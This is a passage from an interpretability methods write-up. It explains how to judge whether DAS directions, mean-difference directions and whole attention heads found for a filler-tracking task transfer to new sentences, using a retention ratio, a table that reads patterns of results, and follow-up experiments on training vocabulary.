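If the DAS score falls from 6 to 3 while the score for the whole heads stays at 4, DAS has a retention of 0.5. If both scores fall by half, its retention is 1. The researcher could decide in advance that a method has failed to transfer if the 95% interval for its retention lies entirely below 0.8. The researcher should also report the raw scores, because the ratio means little when the whole heads have almost no effect.

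| Pattern of results | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Whole heads and mean difference hold up, but DAS falls in one and eight dimensions | Training on the model's answers pulled DAS away from the direction the model uses |
| Whole heads and eight-dimensional DAS hold up, but both single directions fall | The filler occupies several dimensions, and new sentences use a different mixture of them |
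| Whole heads hold up, but every learned direction falls when the words are new | The directions depend on the training vocabulary, or the model represents fillers differently with different words |
| All methods fall, but the model is still accurate | Other components do more of the work on the new sentences |
| All methods fall, and so does the model's accuracy | The test cannot show whether the finding transfers |
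| DAS has a large effect where the whole heads have almost none | The swap works through a pathway the model does not normally use |
| All methods hold up except on the new construction | The model handles that construction at least partly in another way |
| The random direction does nearly as well as DAS | The score responds to almost any change in these heads |

The mean difference can pick up accidental cues. In the earlier spelling example, it would tilt 45 degrees towards the spelling coordinate, further than the direction with the largest effect. If the mean difference still works on new data but DAS does worse, the training sentences probably contained no strong accidental cue at these heads, and the likely cause of the drop is how DAS trains.

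The third pattern needs another experiment. The researcher can train a second DAS direction on sentences that contain the new words but are not in the test set, then run both directions on both vocabularies. If the second direction works on both, the model has a shared direction that the first training run missed. If each direction works only on its own vocabulary, the researcher should train a third on the two vocabularies together and test it on another set of words. If the third direction works on those words, this suggests that the first two had overfitted, and if it doesn't, it is more likely that the model has no single direction for fillers in general.

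Varying the vocabulary of the training data would test whether narrow vocabulary caused the overfitting. The researcher could keep the number of training sentences fixed and build them from 20, 100 or 400 different nouns and verbs. If narrow vocabulary was the cause, retention on new words should rise as the training words become more varied. If retention stays the same, the researcher could next change the number of dimensions or the training objective.
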